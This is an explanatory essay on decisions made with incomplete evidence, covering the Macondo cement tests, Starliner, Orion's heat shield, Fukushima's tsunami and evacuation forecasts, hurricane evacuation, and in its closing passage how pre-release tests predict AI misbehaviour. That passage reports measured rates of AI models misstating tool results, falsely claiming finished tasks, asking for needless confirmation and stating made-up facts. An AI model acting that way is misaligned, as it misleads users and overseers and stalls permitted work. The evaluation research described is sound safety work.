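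Gagliano ran the last simulation without being asked and sent it to BP on the evening of 18 April. Some of its inputs were wrong, including the reservoir pressure and the number of centralisers, which was one too high. Even so, the commission's investigators considered it the most accurate simulation before the blowout. Nobody ran one with the actual positions of the six centralisers.

BP's engineers relied almost entirely on the 14 April simulation, although they knew its data were incomplete. They then disregarded the 18 April simulation, which used better data but produced an unwelcome result. If they distrusted Halliburton's modelling in general, they had just as much reason to doubt the earlier simulation.

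The other question was whether the cement itself would work. Halliburton planned to mix in nitrogen bubbles to make it lighter. If the bubbles in such cement merge or escape before it sets, oil and gas may be able to pass through it. To check for this, laboratory staff let a sample harden and measured the density at its top and bottom. Both densities should have been close to the target of 14.5 pounds per gallon.

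| Approximate date of test | Top | Bottom | When BP received the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 February | 16.8 | 17.6 | Left out of the report sent to BP |
| 17 February | 15.9 | 15.9 | 8 March |
| 13 April | 15.7 | 15.1 | Left out of the reports sent to BP |
| 18 April | 15.0 | 15.0 | 26 April |

The crew finished pumping the cement at 12:35 a.m. on 20 April. By then, three tests had indicated an unstable foam, and BP had received only one of those results. The fourth test gave a borderline result. Halliburton later produced a computer record as evidence that the laboratory had finished this test on the afternoon of 19 April, before pumping began. The investigators could neither confirm nor reject this, and Halliburton never claimed that any of its engineers had read the result in time.

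None of the four tests used the exact recipe the crew pumped, which contained slightly more of a chemical that delays setting than the April samples. On 17 April, a strength test of the final recipe was also still pending. Brian Morel, a BP engineer, wrote to Gagliano that without it "it's hard to ensure we will get what we need".

After the accident, the oil company Chevron tested the same kind of cement for the commission and couldn't produce a stable foam in any of nine tests. The investigators concluded that the foam at Macondo was very likely unstable. The disaster was still avoidable, but the crew later misread a pressure test that could have revealed the leak. The well blew out on the evening of 20 April. The National Academies' *Macondo Well-Deepwater Horizon Blowout* reports that 11 workers died, 16 were seriously injured and nearly 5 million barrels of oil spilled.

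BP could have waited for the remaining results and for suitable centralisers. It could also have pumped the cement and then lowered an instrument into the well to check the seal. Most companies would have left that check until later, but the investigators thought BP needed it sooner because the cement job was difficult and the cement would soon be the only barrier in the well against oil and gas.

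The engineers weighed the risk of a jammed pipe against the risk of a poor seal, which they expected to repair by pumping in more cement. One of them, Brett Cocales, wrote that he "would rather have to squeeze than get stuck" ("squeeze" is the term for that repair). His choice made sense if a poor seal was reversible. But neither BP nor Halliburton seems to have considered that using too few centralisers might make a blowout more likely, so the engineers left the largest possible loss out of their comparison.

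### Starliner's return without its crew

NASA was more cautious in 2024. In June, Boeing's Starliner capsule carried astronauts Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams to the International Space Station on a test flight meant to last eight days. Several of the small thrusters that steer the capsule failed on the way. NASA and Boeing spent the summer firing thrusters in orbit and on the ground to find out why.

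Engineers learned a good deal about the failures of Starliner's thrusters, but not enough to predict how the thrusters would perform on the way home. Ken Bowersox, a senior NASA official, told reporters that "we just don't know how much we can use the thrusters" before a problem occurs, SpaceNews reported. Steve Stich, who managed the programme, thought NASA would have chosen differently if it had had an accurate prediction for the whole return, according to Astronomy's *NASA announces Boeing Starliner will return to Earth without crew*.

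NASA could bring the astronauts home in Starliner or keep them on the station until a SpaceX capsule had room for them. In August, NASA (2024) announced that Starliner would return empty, which would also give engineers more data on the thrusters. Bowersox and Stich described the decision as very close. Starliner landed safely in September, and the astronauts returned in March 2025.

NASA officially attributed its decision to uncertainty and a lack of agreement among its experts. This resembles Brian Hill's confidence approach. NASA could decide against bringing the crew home on Starliner without believing that the thrusters would probably fail, because it lacked the confidence it requires when lives are at stake and had another way to return them. Without the SpaceX capsule, the same evidence might have justified using Starliner.

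On 19 February 2026, NASA's administrator, Jared Isaacman, classified Starliner's test flight as a Type A mishap, the agency's most serious category. NASA's reasons were the loss of manoeuvrability as the capsule approached the station and the resulting financial damage, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA Classifies Starliner CFT as Type-A Mishap, Leadership Changes Coming*. The classification is therefore not a criticism of the decision to return Starliner empty. ClickOrlando's *NASA boss blasts Boeing, agency managers for Starliner's botched astronaut flight* (2026) reports that Isaacman did criticise the failure to classify the flight this way from the start, which he attributed to internal pressure to keep Boeing on board and flights on schedule.

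Investigators were still looking into the technical causes when NASA released its report in 2026, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *NASA Report Reveals the Failures That Left Two Astronauts Stranded*. Waiting a few more weeks in 2024 would probably not have produced the missing prediction.

### Why Orion's heat shield lost material

Orion is the capsule that NASA uses for its Artemis flights to the Moon. Its heat shield is made of 186 blocks of Avcoat, a material that is supposed to char and wear away gradually as the capsule re-enters the atmosphere. According to NASA's *After 15 Years, 1,000 Tests, Orion's Heat Shield Ready*, engineers tested Orion's heat-protection materials more than 1,000 times in arc jets, machines that blast a sample with extremely hot gas. Artemis I, the first of the flights, carried no crew, and one of its main purposes was to certify the shield.

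Orion returned safely in December 2022, but its heat shield had worn away in more than 100 places, and chunks of charred material had broken off. Engineers had not expected this from the earlier tests. In a report on NASA's readiness for the next flight, the NASA Office of Inspector General (2024) listed the shield among several problems that posed "significant risks to the safety of the crew".

NASA traced the problem to Orion's method of re-entry, in which the capsule dips into the atmosphere, skips back out and then re-enters for its final descent. Between the two dips, the heating weakened, but heat already stored in the shield kept producing gas inside its Avcoat material. Strong heating quickly turns the outer layer into a porous char that lets this gas escape. With weaker heating, the char formed more slowly and the gas could not escape, so pressure rose until the material cracked.

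NASA had simulated the skip on the ground before the flight, but at much higher heating rates than Orion later experienced. The higher heating produced the porous char that prevents cracking, so the test did not reveal the problem. As with Crater, the test looked conservative, here because it was harsher than the flight, but whether it really was depended on a mechanism that engineers did not yet understand.

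The evidence for NASA's explanation is good. Some areas of the shield were porous before the flight, and none of them cracked. Engineers also improved an arc jet to reproduce the flight conditions more accurately, and produced the same kind of crack in Avcoat there. They ran 121 tests after the flight. An independent team led by Paul Hill, a former shuttle flight director, reviewed the work for three months and agreed with NASA about the cause.

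### Keeping the shield and changing the flight

NASA already had a shield made of the same material for Artemis II, which would carry four astronauts around the Moon. It could replace the shield with a more porous one, but an expert told Scientific American that this would delay the flight further. It could also send Orion around the Moon without a crew again, which would test any changes without risking lives but would use up another rocket and take more time.

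NASA kept the heat shield and changed the re-entry path. The new path shortened the heating period from 14 minutes to 8, so that gas would have less time to build up inside the Avcoat.

Charles Camarda, an engineer and former astronaut who flew on the first shuttle mission after the loss of Columbia, opposed this decision. He argued that NASA's model of cracking couldn't predict when chunks would break off, and that the new path would do little to help. In January 2026, Isaacman invited him to a meeting where NASA's engineers presented their findings. Berger's Ars Technica report, *Is Orion's heat shield really safe?* (2026), described Isaacman as having "full confidence" in the shield afterwards. According to Zimmerman's *Former astronaut once again blasts NASA decision to fly Artemis-2 manned*, Camarda replied that the meeting hadn't eased his concerns and that Berger's article was wrong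 to suggest it had.

Camarda's point about the model is strong. To predict the loss of a chunk, engineers need to know where a crack will start, how far it will spread and whether the piece will come loose. Explaining why the material cracks doesn't answer all of these questions. NASA wrote that its engineers could predict how the spacecraft would respond to a change in the material or the conditions, but cracking a block in an arc jet falls well short of showing that they could do so for a whole shield in flight.

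Camarda's point about the new path was harder to settle before the flight. NASA had reason to expect less cracking, because trapped gas takes time to build up pressure. But 8 minutes might still have been long enough for that, and any estimate of the improvement depended on the same understanding of cracking that he doubted.

### Testing what happens if the model is wrong

NASA relied on more than the cracking model. According to Berger, its engineers tested what would happen if whole blocks of Avcoat came off and exposed the structure underneath to the heat. They found that the capsule would stay intact and the crew would survive. NASA had also used wind tunnels to test various patterns of lost char, to check its calculations of how hot gas would flow over a damaged shield.

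These tests answer a different question from the cracking model. In simplified form,

chance of losing the crew = chance of losing a block × chance of losing the crew if a block is lost.

A cracking model estimates only the first of these two chances. Suppose, with invented figures, that its estimate of the chance of losing a block is 1%, but there is a 20% chance that the model is irrelevant. If it is irrelevant, losing a block might be certain. The overall chance of losing a block could then be as high as 0.8 × 1% + 20%, or about 21%. If nobody knows whether the crew would survive the loss of a block, the chance of losing the crew could also be 21%.

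Now suppose tests show that the crew would have a 2% chance of dying if the shield lost a block. The overall risk is then at most 0.4%. Even if the cracking model is worthless and the shield is certain to lose a block, the risk is only 2%. Such tests would therefore give NASA a reason to fly even if it accepted much of Camarda's criticism of the cracking model.

The tests of the consequences of losing a block could be wrong too. If they have a 10% chance of being irrelevant, the probability that losing a block kills the crew could be as high as 0.9 × 2% + 10%, or about 12%. If the two doubts are independent, multiplying this by 21% gives an overall risk of up to 2.5%. But if the tests could be irrelevant only when the cracking model is too, perhaps because both depend on the same mistaken idea of how the shield heats up, the overall risk could be about 10%.

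Columbia shows how an untested limit on harm can mislead people. The day after launch, a NASA manager noted in a log that analysis supported a safe re-entry even after "an impact that penetrates the system", which was also a claim about what would happen if the expected protection failed. But in the later test, foam punched a hole about 400 millimetres across, and Columbia didn't survive the damage to its wing. A limit on harm is useful only if engineers have tested it for damage as severe as the failure could cause.

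For Orion, this means asking how many neighbouring blocks the structure could lose and how long it could withstand the heat. Losing one block is much less severe than losing a large part of the shield. But engineers can heat a sample of the structure more easily than they can predict the path of every crack in 186 blocks. Tests of what happens when blocks are lost were therefore a better basis for flying than the cracking model, though engineers still had to judge the worst damage to plan for.

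### Does a safe return prove the decision right?

Artemis II returned on 10 April 2026 with all four astronauts safe. Its heat shield had lost material in about nine places, compared with more than 100 on Artemis I. NASA (2026) reported that the losses were also smaller and that the shield had performed as arc jet tests after Artemis I suggested it would.

The crew's survival is, by itself, weak evidence of how large the risk was. Suppose someone had thought the chance of losing the crew was equally likely to be 1% or 20%. A safe return would have been 99% likely in the first case and 80% likely in the second. By Bayes' rule, the safe return raises the probability that the risk was 1% from 50% to only 55%. By the calculation behind the rule of three, one flight without a disaster is consistent, at the usual 95% level, with a risk as high as 95%.

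The number of loss sites is more informative. If the new path had made no difference, the shield would probably have lost material in about 100 places again. A drop to nine is hard to explain by chance, even if the number varies a lot from flight to flight, so it is substantial evidence against Camarda's prediction that the new path would do little. The comparison is imperfect because the two shields may have differed in other ways, such as how porous their blocks were. NASA also planned to X-ray the shield during the summer, which could reveal cracks that hadn't yet released any material.

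The flight did much less to answer his objection to the cracking model. Its results agreed with the arc jet tests, which supports NASA's explanation, especially since the tests came first. But the fact that fewer chunks broke off doesn't show that the model could have predicted their number or size. The flight also didn't test NASA's claim that the crew would survive the loss of whole blocks, because the shield lost none.

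Whether NASA decided well depends on what it knew before launch and what else it could have done. Flying was defensible because NASA had a well-supported explanation of the damage, a change that addressed the cause, and tests of what would happen if that change failed. Another uncrewed flight would have been safer for the astronauts, but people can reasonably disagree about whether it would have been worth the cost. If Artemis II had ended in disaster, the arguments for and against launching would have been the same, though the disaster would have been evidence that NASA had underestimated the risk.

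Starliner's safe landing doesn't show that NASA should have put the astronauts on board. If the chance of losing them had been 5%, which is far too high when another capsule is available, Starliner would still have landed safely 19 times out of 20. Refusing to request pictures of Columbia's wing would also have been a bad decision even if the shuttle had returned safely, because the pictures would have taken little effort to get and could have revealed a fatal problem.

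People who judge decisions by their outcomes can also become used to a danger. Debris had hit the shuttle on every flight, and managers gradually came to see these strikes as a maintenance problem. After an earlier mission lost a piece of foam from the same part of the tank, the official case for continuing to fly was that no damage had threatened safety in 112 flights. During Columbia's last flight, Ham called that reasoning "lousy" in an email.

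The physicist Richard Feynman had criticised the same habit after the loss of the shuttle Challenger in 1986. Hot gas had eroded the rubber seals in the shuttle's booster rockets on earlier flights, and managers took the success of those flights as evidence of safety. Feynman replied that the designers had not meant the seals to erode, so the erosion was a warning. The nine places on Orion's shield warrant similar caution, even though nine is a great improvement on 100. NASA is already making more porous Avcoat for the flights that will land on the Moon.

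## What happened when disaster planners had only provisional forecasts?

Disaster planners cannot postpone an earthquake or a hurricane the way NASA could postpone Artemis II while it studied the heat shield. Planners who wait for a better forecast stay exposed to the hazard until they act.

### The 15.7-metre wave

The Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant stood 10 metres above the sea on Japan's Pacific coast. When the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) applied to build it in the 1960s, it assumed a highest water level of 3.1 metres, based on a tsunami from Chile. According to TEPCO's *Background concerning the Evaluation of Safety of Wave Sources*, a new method from the Japan Society of Civil Engineers increased this figure to between 5.4 and 5.7 metres in 2002. TEPCO then raised some pumps and made some buildings watertight.

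TEPCO's calculation assumed that no large tsunami earthquake would occur off Fukushima itself. A few months later, a government earthquake research body concluded that one of about magnitude 8 could occur anywhere along the Japan Trench, the deep-sea boundary between two plates of the Earth's crust, including the part off Fukushima. TEPCO's civil engineers decided to adopt this view in late 2007, while checking the plant against new safety rules. Okuyama's *TEPCO and its governance* describes what followed, largely from court testimony. In spring 2008, a contractor calculated that a tsunami of up to 15.7 metres could hit the plant.

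TEPCO's engineers began to study a breakwater and a seawall. On 31 July 2008, Sakae Muto, the deputy head of the nuclear division, decided to ask the Society of Civil Engineers to examine the government's view, and to keep the old design height until the society answered. A year later, the engineers proposed forming a team from several departments to work on countermeasures. A colleague objected that TEPCO couldn't ask busy manufacturers to design for a wave whose height was undecided. The review had left the height undecided, so it delayed planning as well as construction.

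TEPCO had built no major new defence at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant by 11 March 2011, when a magnitude-9.0 earthquake sent waves of about 14 metres over the site. The water disabled the cooling systems, and three reactors melted down.

### Was the calculation too doubtful to act on?

After the accident, a TEPCO spokesman told Nuclear Engineering International that the company had run the trial voluntarily, "assuming severe conditions without reasonable wave source models". A wave source model describes how the sea floor moves in an earthquake. None existed for the trench off Fukushima, where no such tsunami was on record, so the analysts used the source of a tsunami that struck further north in 1896.

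This defence is partly right. The simulation showed how high the water would rise if an earthquake like the one in 1896 happened off Fukushima, but not how likely such an earthquake was, so it was reasonable to ask outside experts about the likelihood.

But whether a wave could reach the reactors didn't depend on its exact height. Even a wave 30% lower than the calculated one would have been 11 metres high, still above the level of the site. The review could have made the plant look safe only by finding that such an earthquake was very unlikely or that the calculation was badly wrong.

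Toshimichi Kaneto, one of TEPCO's own specialists, testified that he was fairly sure the society would still predict a sizeable tsunami, because there was no technical material to overturn the government's view. His group manager saw Muto's decision as "buying time". Kazuhiko Yamashita, a senior manager who thought defences against a 15.7-metre wave were unrealistic, admitted to prosecutors that there were no particular scientific grounds for overruling the engineers.

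The company looked for other evidence in 2009 and 2010 by searching the coast for sediment from the great tsunami of 869. It found none in the south of Fukushima Prefecture, which gave some support to its doubts. But a tsunami doesn't always leave deposits that survive for a thousand years, and the 15.7-metre figure came from a different earthquake.

Japanese inquiries harshly criticized the delay. A commission appointed by Japan's parliament found a "distortion of risk management" at TEPCO. The Atomic Energy Society of Japan concluded in 2014 that the company had put off necessary measures despite new knowledge about tsunamis. In its first report, in 2012, TEPCO said that its employees could not have imagined such a disaster. Its second report, in 2013, was more self-critical, but Okuyama notes that in court the company continued to defend its earlier precautions as appropriate.

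### Precautions that don't need an exact height

A seawall takes years to build, and engineers need a wave height to design it. Some other precautions depend much less on the height. For example, TEPCO could have made the rooms that held vital electrical equipment watertight. The Asahi Shimbun's *‘Angry’ court ruling blasts former TEPCO execs’ inaction* (2022) reports that, according to a Tokyo court, operators had already done this in parts of Fukushima Daiichi and at other companies' plants. The court judged that the work would have taken about two years, and Muto made his decision two years and seven months before the tsunami. TEPCO shareholders suggested an emergency power source on higher ground, according to EurAsian Times' *Worst Nuclear Disaster Since Chernobyl*.

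A generator on a hill is useful whether the wave is 11 metres high or 16, and its owner can move or sell it if the review finds no danger. But the company would also have needed switchgear and cables that stayed dry. A few of the plant's generators survived the tsunami but couldn't supply the reactors, because the water had ruined the switchgear that distributes the power.

By a rough calculation, such measures could have been worth billions of yen even to someone who doubted the 2008 run. Suppose TEPCO had given the government's view only a 20% chance of being right, and that if it was right, the chance of a disastrous flood was 1% a year. (Both figures are invented.) Measures that took two years to install would have protected the plant during the third year of a three-year review, when the chance of a flood was 0.2 × 1% = 0.2%. The court put TEPCO's costs for dismantling, compensation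 and cleanup at 13.3 trillion yen, so the expected loss in that year was about 27 billion yen. If the measures would have prevented half of that loss, they were worth up to 13 billion yen, even if TEPCO scrapped them after the review.

### How the courts have ruled

Japanese courts have disagreed about whether TEPCO's executives should have acted on the calculation, but the higher courts have sided with the executives.

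In the only criminal case, a Tokyo court acquitted three former TEPCO executives in 2019. TRT World's *Japan court acquits ex-TEPCO bosses over Fukushima disaster* reports that the verdict depended on whether they could have predicted the tsunami. Defendant Ichiro Takekuro told the court that "it is difficult to deal with issues that are uncertain and obscure". An appeal court upheld the acquittals, and the Supreme Court made Takekuro's and Muto's final on 5 March 2025, after the third defendant had died, according to CNIC's *Former TEPCO Management Not Responsible for Fukushima Nuclear Disaster?*.

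Shareholders initially won a civil case against four former executives. In July 2022, the Tokyo District Court ordered the executives to pay the company 13 trillion yen. The court found that they could have prevented the disaster by taking the available science more seriously (Yamaguchi, *Japan court holds utility execs liable for Fukushima crisis*, 2022). The Tokyo High Court overturned the order on 6 June 2025 because it found that the executives could not have foreseen so large a tsunami (JURIST, *Japan high court overturns Fukushima disaster compensation ruling*, 2025). TerraDaily reported that the shareholders said they would take the case to the Supreme Court.

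Evacuees have also sued the government for failing to make TEPCO act. The Supreme Court ruled in June 2022 that the state wasn't liable and dismissed appeals in nine more such cases on 22 January 2026, according to *The State of Fukushima's Recovery 15 Years after 3/11*. Lower courts have followed the 2022 ruling. In 2026, an Osaka court ordered TEPCO alone to pay, under a law that makes nuclear plant operators liable regardless of fault, Jiji Press reported. A Tokyo court also awarded damages against TEPCO but not the state that year, according to the South Korean broadcaster SBS's *일본 법원 "도쿄전력, 후쿠시마 원전 피해 주민 212명에 5억 원 배상"*.

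One argument for the government is that a better seawall would have failed anyway. TRT World's *Tokyo court only holds utility responsible to compensate Fukushima evacuees* describes a High Court ruling that a wall based on the estimate of the time would not have stopped the flooding. This is plausible because the real earthquake released roughly eleven times as much energy as the magnitude-8.3 one in TEPCO's study. The argument is much weaker against watertight rooms combined with power supplies on high ground, because these depend less on an accurate forecast of the wave.

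Hiroyuki Kawai, a lawyer for the shareholders, complained that if executives are liable only for what science can predict, nobody will ever be liable for ignoring a tsunami, according to an Associated Press report carried by MarketBeat. His worry is reasonable, but a court has good reason to demand much stronger evidence before it imprisons or bankrupts someone than a planner needs before buying a generator. So the acquittals don't show that TEPCO was right to wait without protection.

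### A forecast with the release rate missing

After the tsunami, officials had to decide which residents should leave and when. Japan had a simulation system for this purpose, SPEEDI, which predicts how radioactive material will drift and what doses people will receive. Instruments at the plant normally supply it with the release rate, the amount of material escaping each hour.

Instrument data from the Fukushima Dai-ichi plant stopped arriving on the first afternoon of the accident. The government's Investigation Committee found in *Emergency Response Measures Primarily Implemented outside the Fukushima Dai-ichi Nuclear Power Station* that relay equipment had lost power. TEPCO had meant to connect it to a backup battery in November 2010, but the cable was too short and nobody finished the job. The battery might have lasted only about two hours. The government's data line also failed that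 afternoon.

SPEEDI's operators therefore assumed a release of 1 becquerel an hour, an absurdly small amount, and ran the program every hour. These runs are still informative because, for a steady release,

concentration at a place = release rate × dilution on the way there.

The program calculates the dilution from the wind and the terrain. If a run shows five times as much material over one village as over another, that ratio holds for a steady release of any size. The run also shows which way the material would drift and roughly when it would arrive. It can't show whether the dose in either village would be dangerous, or whether any material has escaped.

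When the release changes from hour to hour, analysts need a separate run for each hour, and the total dose depends on how much escaped in each hour. This is one reason predicted directions at a given time are more reliable than comparisons of total dose.

A single measurement can supply the missing scale. Suppose a run with the assumed release gives 2 units at a radiation meter and 5 units in a village (the figures are invented). If the meter then reads 40 microsieverts an hour, the village should be getting about 100. This estimate is rough because a small error in the plume's position can make the calculated level at one spot several times too high or too low. Yamazawa's *Roles and Limitations of Atmospheric Dispersion Calculations* cites a test of a related program on the Chernobyl accident, in which the calculated fallout was within a factor of five of the measured amount at about 65%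 of the locations.

### The evacuation orders and the wind

The agencies that received SPEEDI's hourly results didn't use them to plan the evacuation because they thought runs based on an assumed release did not indicate real radiation levels. The table compares the government's orders with the runs.

| Order | Where SPEEDI predicted that material would drift |
|---|---|
| 11 March, 21:23: leave the area within 3 km | Out to sea until 05:00 |
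| 12 March, 05:44: leave the area within 10 km | Out to sea until noon, then over land in changing directions |
| 12 March, 18:25: leave the area within 20 km | North at first, then mostly out to sea until the next morning |
| 15 March, 11:00: stay indoors from 20 to 30 km | South-west, then west to north-west from 13:00 until 02:00, then south to south-east |

The first three evacuation orders were fairly lucky. On the morning of 12 March, for example, people could have left in any direction over land with little risk of meeting the plume.

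On 15 March, the plant released much more material. Despite the order to stay indoors, the city of Minamisoma helped residents who wanted to leave, and many went north-west to Iitate and Kawamata. The town of Namie moved its people inland to Nihonmatsu. The committee concluded that those who left around 15:00 had probably travelled in the same direction as the radioactive material.

Chino's *Verification! Predicted Information Provided from SPEEDI during the Fukushima Daiichi Nuclear Accident* reports that at 06:51 that morning the nuclear safety agency received a special run that predicted contamination to the north-west. A similar run helped the science ministry send a monitoring team there, and that evening the team measured 330 microsieverts an hour in Namie, thousands of times the normal level. The ministry thus trusted the predicted direction enough to choose where to measure, but nobody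 used it to advise the people on the roads.

Publishing the SPEEDI results took weeks. On 16 March, senior officials at the science ministry agreed that the Nuclear Safety Commission should take over SPEEDI, but the commission didn't understand that it had been put in charge. It released a first result on 23 March. The agencies published the rest by 3 May, after press criticism and an order from the chief cabinet secretary.

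### Should SPEEDI have guided the evacuation?

The government's committee argued in its *Wrap-up and Recommendations* that the SPEEDI runs would have let towns and residents choose a better time or direction to leave. SPEEDI predicted that the wind would carry the radioactive material away from their routes on the morning of 16 March, so people could have stayed indoors on 15 March and left then. An independent commission and a government report to the International Atomic Energy Agency also concluded that officials should have used SPEEDI. The Diet's commission disagreed. It thought such predictions were of limited use for evacuation and that Japan should improve its radiation monitoring instead.

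Later comparisons with measurements support the committee on direction and timing. Chino, who worked for the agency that developed SPEEDI, found that the runs reproduced the plume's main movements on 12, 15 and 16 March, usually with a lag of a few hours. The runs did badly in nearly calm weather, when material spread in several directions at once. Yamazawa, of Nagoya University, reached a similar conclusion and put the uncertainty at about 45 degrees in direction and a few hours in arrival time.

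Those margins are wide but still useful. The plant is on the coast, so people can flee inland in a range of directions spanning about 180 degrees. Knowing the plume's direction to within 45 degrees on either side rules out about half of that range. A margin of three hours around the drift predicted on 15 March would mean avoiding the roads to the north-west from 10:00 until 05:00 the next day.

Forecasts also had to arrive in time to be used. Hourly runs were available without a request, but after the hydrogen explosion at 15:36 on 12 March, the safety agency asked for a special run, which it received by 16:49. Radiation rose in the direction of Namie at about 17:00 and towards Minamisoma between 19:00 and 20:00. The special run came too late to organise anything in Namie, but it left more than two hours to act in Minamisoma.

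The commission's objection is strong when people are deciding whether to leave, because that decision depends on the dose, which can't be calculated from an assumed release. If the plant might soon release far more, staying indoors another night could be the wrong choice even with the plume overhead. The objection is much weaker once people are leaving anyway, because they still have to choose a road and a time.

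Japan's later policy is closer to the commission's view. In October 2014, its new Nuclear Regulation Authority decided not to use SPEEDI for evacuation decisions because nobody can reliably predict when a damaged reactor will release material or how much. Instead, people within about 5 kilometres leave when conditions at the plant reach a defined level of emergency, if possible before any release. Those between about 5 and 30 kilometres first stay indoors. They leave within hours if measured radiation exceeds 500 microsieverts an hour, and within about a week if it exceeds 20. In 2016, the government let local authorities use drift predictions at their discretion.

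The new rules avoid the worst failure of 2011, when officials lacked a number that the plan required. But the rules depend on working radiation meters, and in 2011 systematic monitoring didn't begin until 15 March. Under these rules, people in the outer zone also move only after contamination has arrived. A wind forecast would still help them avoid travelling with the next plume, so excluding it from the national plan seems wasteful.

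### Better forecasts that leave less time

Hurricane forecasters face an easier version of the problem because they have a long record. They issue a new forecast every few hours, and they know from past storms how quickly the errors shrink as landfall approaches. But a large city can take days to evacuate, so officials have to decide whether to evacuate before the most accurate forecasts are available.

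People can die if an evacuation is ordered too late or if they flee a storm that lands elsewhere. In August 2005, New Orleans ordered everyone to leave less than a day before Hurricane Katrina struck, and many people were still in the city when it flooded. Less than four weeks later, more than two million people fled the Houston area ahead of Hurricane Rita. Dozens died in the evacuation, and the storm came ashore further east.

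Under the traditional rule, planners compare the cost of evacuating with the loss it would prevent. If an evacuation costs 10 units and prevents a loss of 100 when a hurricane strikes, the city should evacuate whenever the chance of a strike is above 10%. Regnier and Harr (2006), in *A Dynamic Decision Model Applied to Hurricane Landfall*, objected that the rule leaves out future forecasts, which is also why the town built its sea wall too soon.

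An invented example shows the difference. A hurricane is 72 hours away, with a 20% chance of striking the city, so the traditional rule calls for evacuation now at a cost of 10. In 24 hours, a new forecast will raise the chance to 50% (which happens three times in eight) or lower it to 2% (five times in eight). A hurried evacuation at that point would cost 12. If the city waits, and then evacuates only after the worse forecast, its expected cost is

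3/8 × 12 + 5/8 × 0.02 × 100 = 5.75.

| | Evacuate at 72 hours | Wait until 48 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Expected cost | 10 | 5.75 |
| Evacuations that turn out to be false alarms | 80% | 50% |
| Strikes for which the city didn't evacuate | 0% | 6% |

This assumes that everyone can still get out in 48 hours. If some can't, the city still suffers a share *s* of the 100-unit loss if the hurricane strikes, and the expected loss from waiting rises to 5.75 + 18.75*s*. Waiting is better only if *s* is below about 23%. Given the same forecast, a city with few roads out may therefore be right to evacuate at 72 hours, while a better-connected city should wait for an update.

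Regnier and Harr did this for a sequence of forecasts. They used historical storm tracks to estimate how likely a hurricane in a given position is to move in each direction next. From this they calculated how the chance of a strike could change before landfall, and the best decision at each stage. For illustrative decision-makers in Norfolk, Virginia, and Galveston, Texas, planning for future forecasts reduced expected costs by up to 8% compared with applying the traditional rule to each forecast. The saving depended on the decision-maker's costs and options. It was much smaller than in the example, where a single new forecast removes most of the uncertainty.

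Regnier (2008) found in *Public Evacuation Decisions and Hurricane Track Uncertainty* that, with typical evacuation times, officials who want no more than a 10% chance of failing to evacuate before a hurricane strikes must accept that at least 76% of evacuations will be false alarms. A city that evacuates four times and is hit once may have decided well every time. Residents may still see the false alarms as mistakes, and some may ignore the next order, an effect the 76% figure does not include.

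Regnier also estimated that large cities could save hundreds of millions of dollars a year on average if they could decide 48 hours ahead instead of 72. Cities could gain that day by evacuating faster, for example by opening all lanes of a motorway to outbound traffic.

Better forecasting has since provided much of the same gain. In the mid-2000s, the US National Hurricane Center's forecasts of an Atlantic storm's position were off by an average of about 180 kilometres two days ahead and about 270 kilometres three days ahead. By the early 2020s, the three-day error had fallen to about 180 kilometres. In the example, this would be like having the 50% or 2% forecast at 72 hours, when an evacuation still costs 10. The expected cost would fall from 5.75 to 5 without waiting. The 76% is probably too high for today's forecasts. However, growing coastal populations can lengthen evacuations, which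 offsets some of the gain.

A storm's strength is harder to forecast than its track. In October 2023, Hurricane Otis grew from a tropical storm to the highest hurricane category in about a day before it hit Acapulco, Mexico, and forecasters hadn't predicted it. A city that plans to decide on evacuation 48 hours before landfall because it trusts the predicted track could judge a storm too weak to flee, then see it become dangerous with only a day left.

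## Can tests before release predict how an AI system will behave in use?

Hurricane forecasters learn how far to trust their forecasts by comparing them with what the storms did. AI developers can check their pre-release tests in a similar way, because they release new models every few months and can then count how often each one misbehaves.

In an evaluation before release, people give a new AI model questions or tasks and judge what it does. This tests the real model in artificial surroundings, so it is more like the arc jet tests of Orion's heat shield than the crew's simulation of a gas leak. Like the arc jet tests, an evaluation can miss a failure if the artificial conditions differ from the real ones in a way that matters.

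Many evaluations use questions chosen because they are likely to provoke bad answers. Such evaluations can show that a model can fail, but not how often it will fail in ordinary use.

### Replaying real conversations

OpenAI, the company behind the chatbot ChatGPT, tried to forecast those rates. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe a method called deployment simulation, in which an unreleased model answers real requests that people made to an earlier model:

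1. Take a random sample of recent conversations with the earlier model and remove identifying details.
2. Cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages and let the new model write the next reply.
3. Search the replies for new kinds of misbehaviour.
4. Have another AI model check the replies for each known kind. The share of bad replies is the forecast.
5. After release, apply the same checks to real conversations with the new model and compare.

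The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026 (GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4). It tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, from hateful content to false claims of having finished a task.

The main test was on GPT-5.4. The researchers registered their forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the model's release. They then improved the simulation and registered new forecasts on 20 April, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective.

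### How accurate were the forecasts?

A developer would first want to know whether each kind of misbehaviour will become more or less common. Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with OpenAI's older tests on nine kinds of disallowed content. The older tests reuse real prompts that had provoked bad replies. In 13 cases, the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one release to the next. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them (92%) and the older tests in 7 (54%).

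Thirteen cases is a small sample, and nine of them come from the retrospective forecasts. Three of the older tests' six misses concerned extremist content. No model gave a bad answer on that topic in those tests, so they predicted no change. Without those three cases, the score is 9 out of 10, against 7 out of 10 for the older tests.

The simulation also predicts the rates themselves. Across 60 forecasts, predicted and real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. Some kinds of misbehaviour are over 100 times as common as others, so anyone who knows which ones are common will get a high correlation, even without forecasting each rate accurately. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for simply assuming that GPT-5.2's rates would continue.

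The researchers had decided in advance to compare the simulation mainly with the assumption that rates would not change, and the simulation was no more accurate overall. Its predictions were closer for 8 of the 11 kinds of misbehaviour whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but for only 3 of the other 9. Assuming no change is hard to improve on when rates change little, but developers can't use it to predict that a misbehaviour will get worse.

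The table shows two good forecasts and two bad ones, as rates per 100,000 replies.

| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2, real | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing the results of tools | 65 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Presenting made-up facts as true | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
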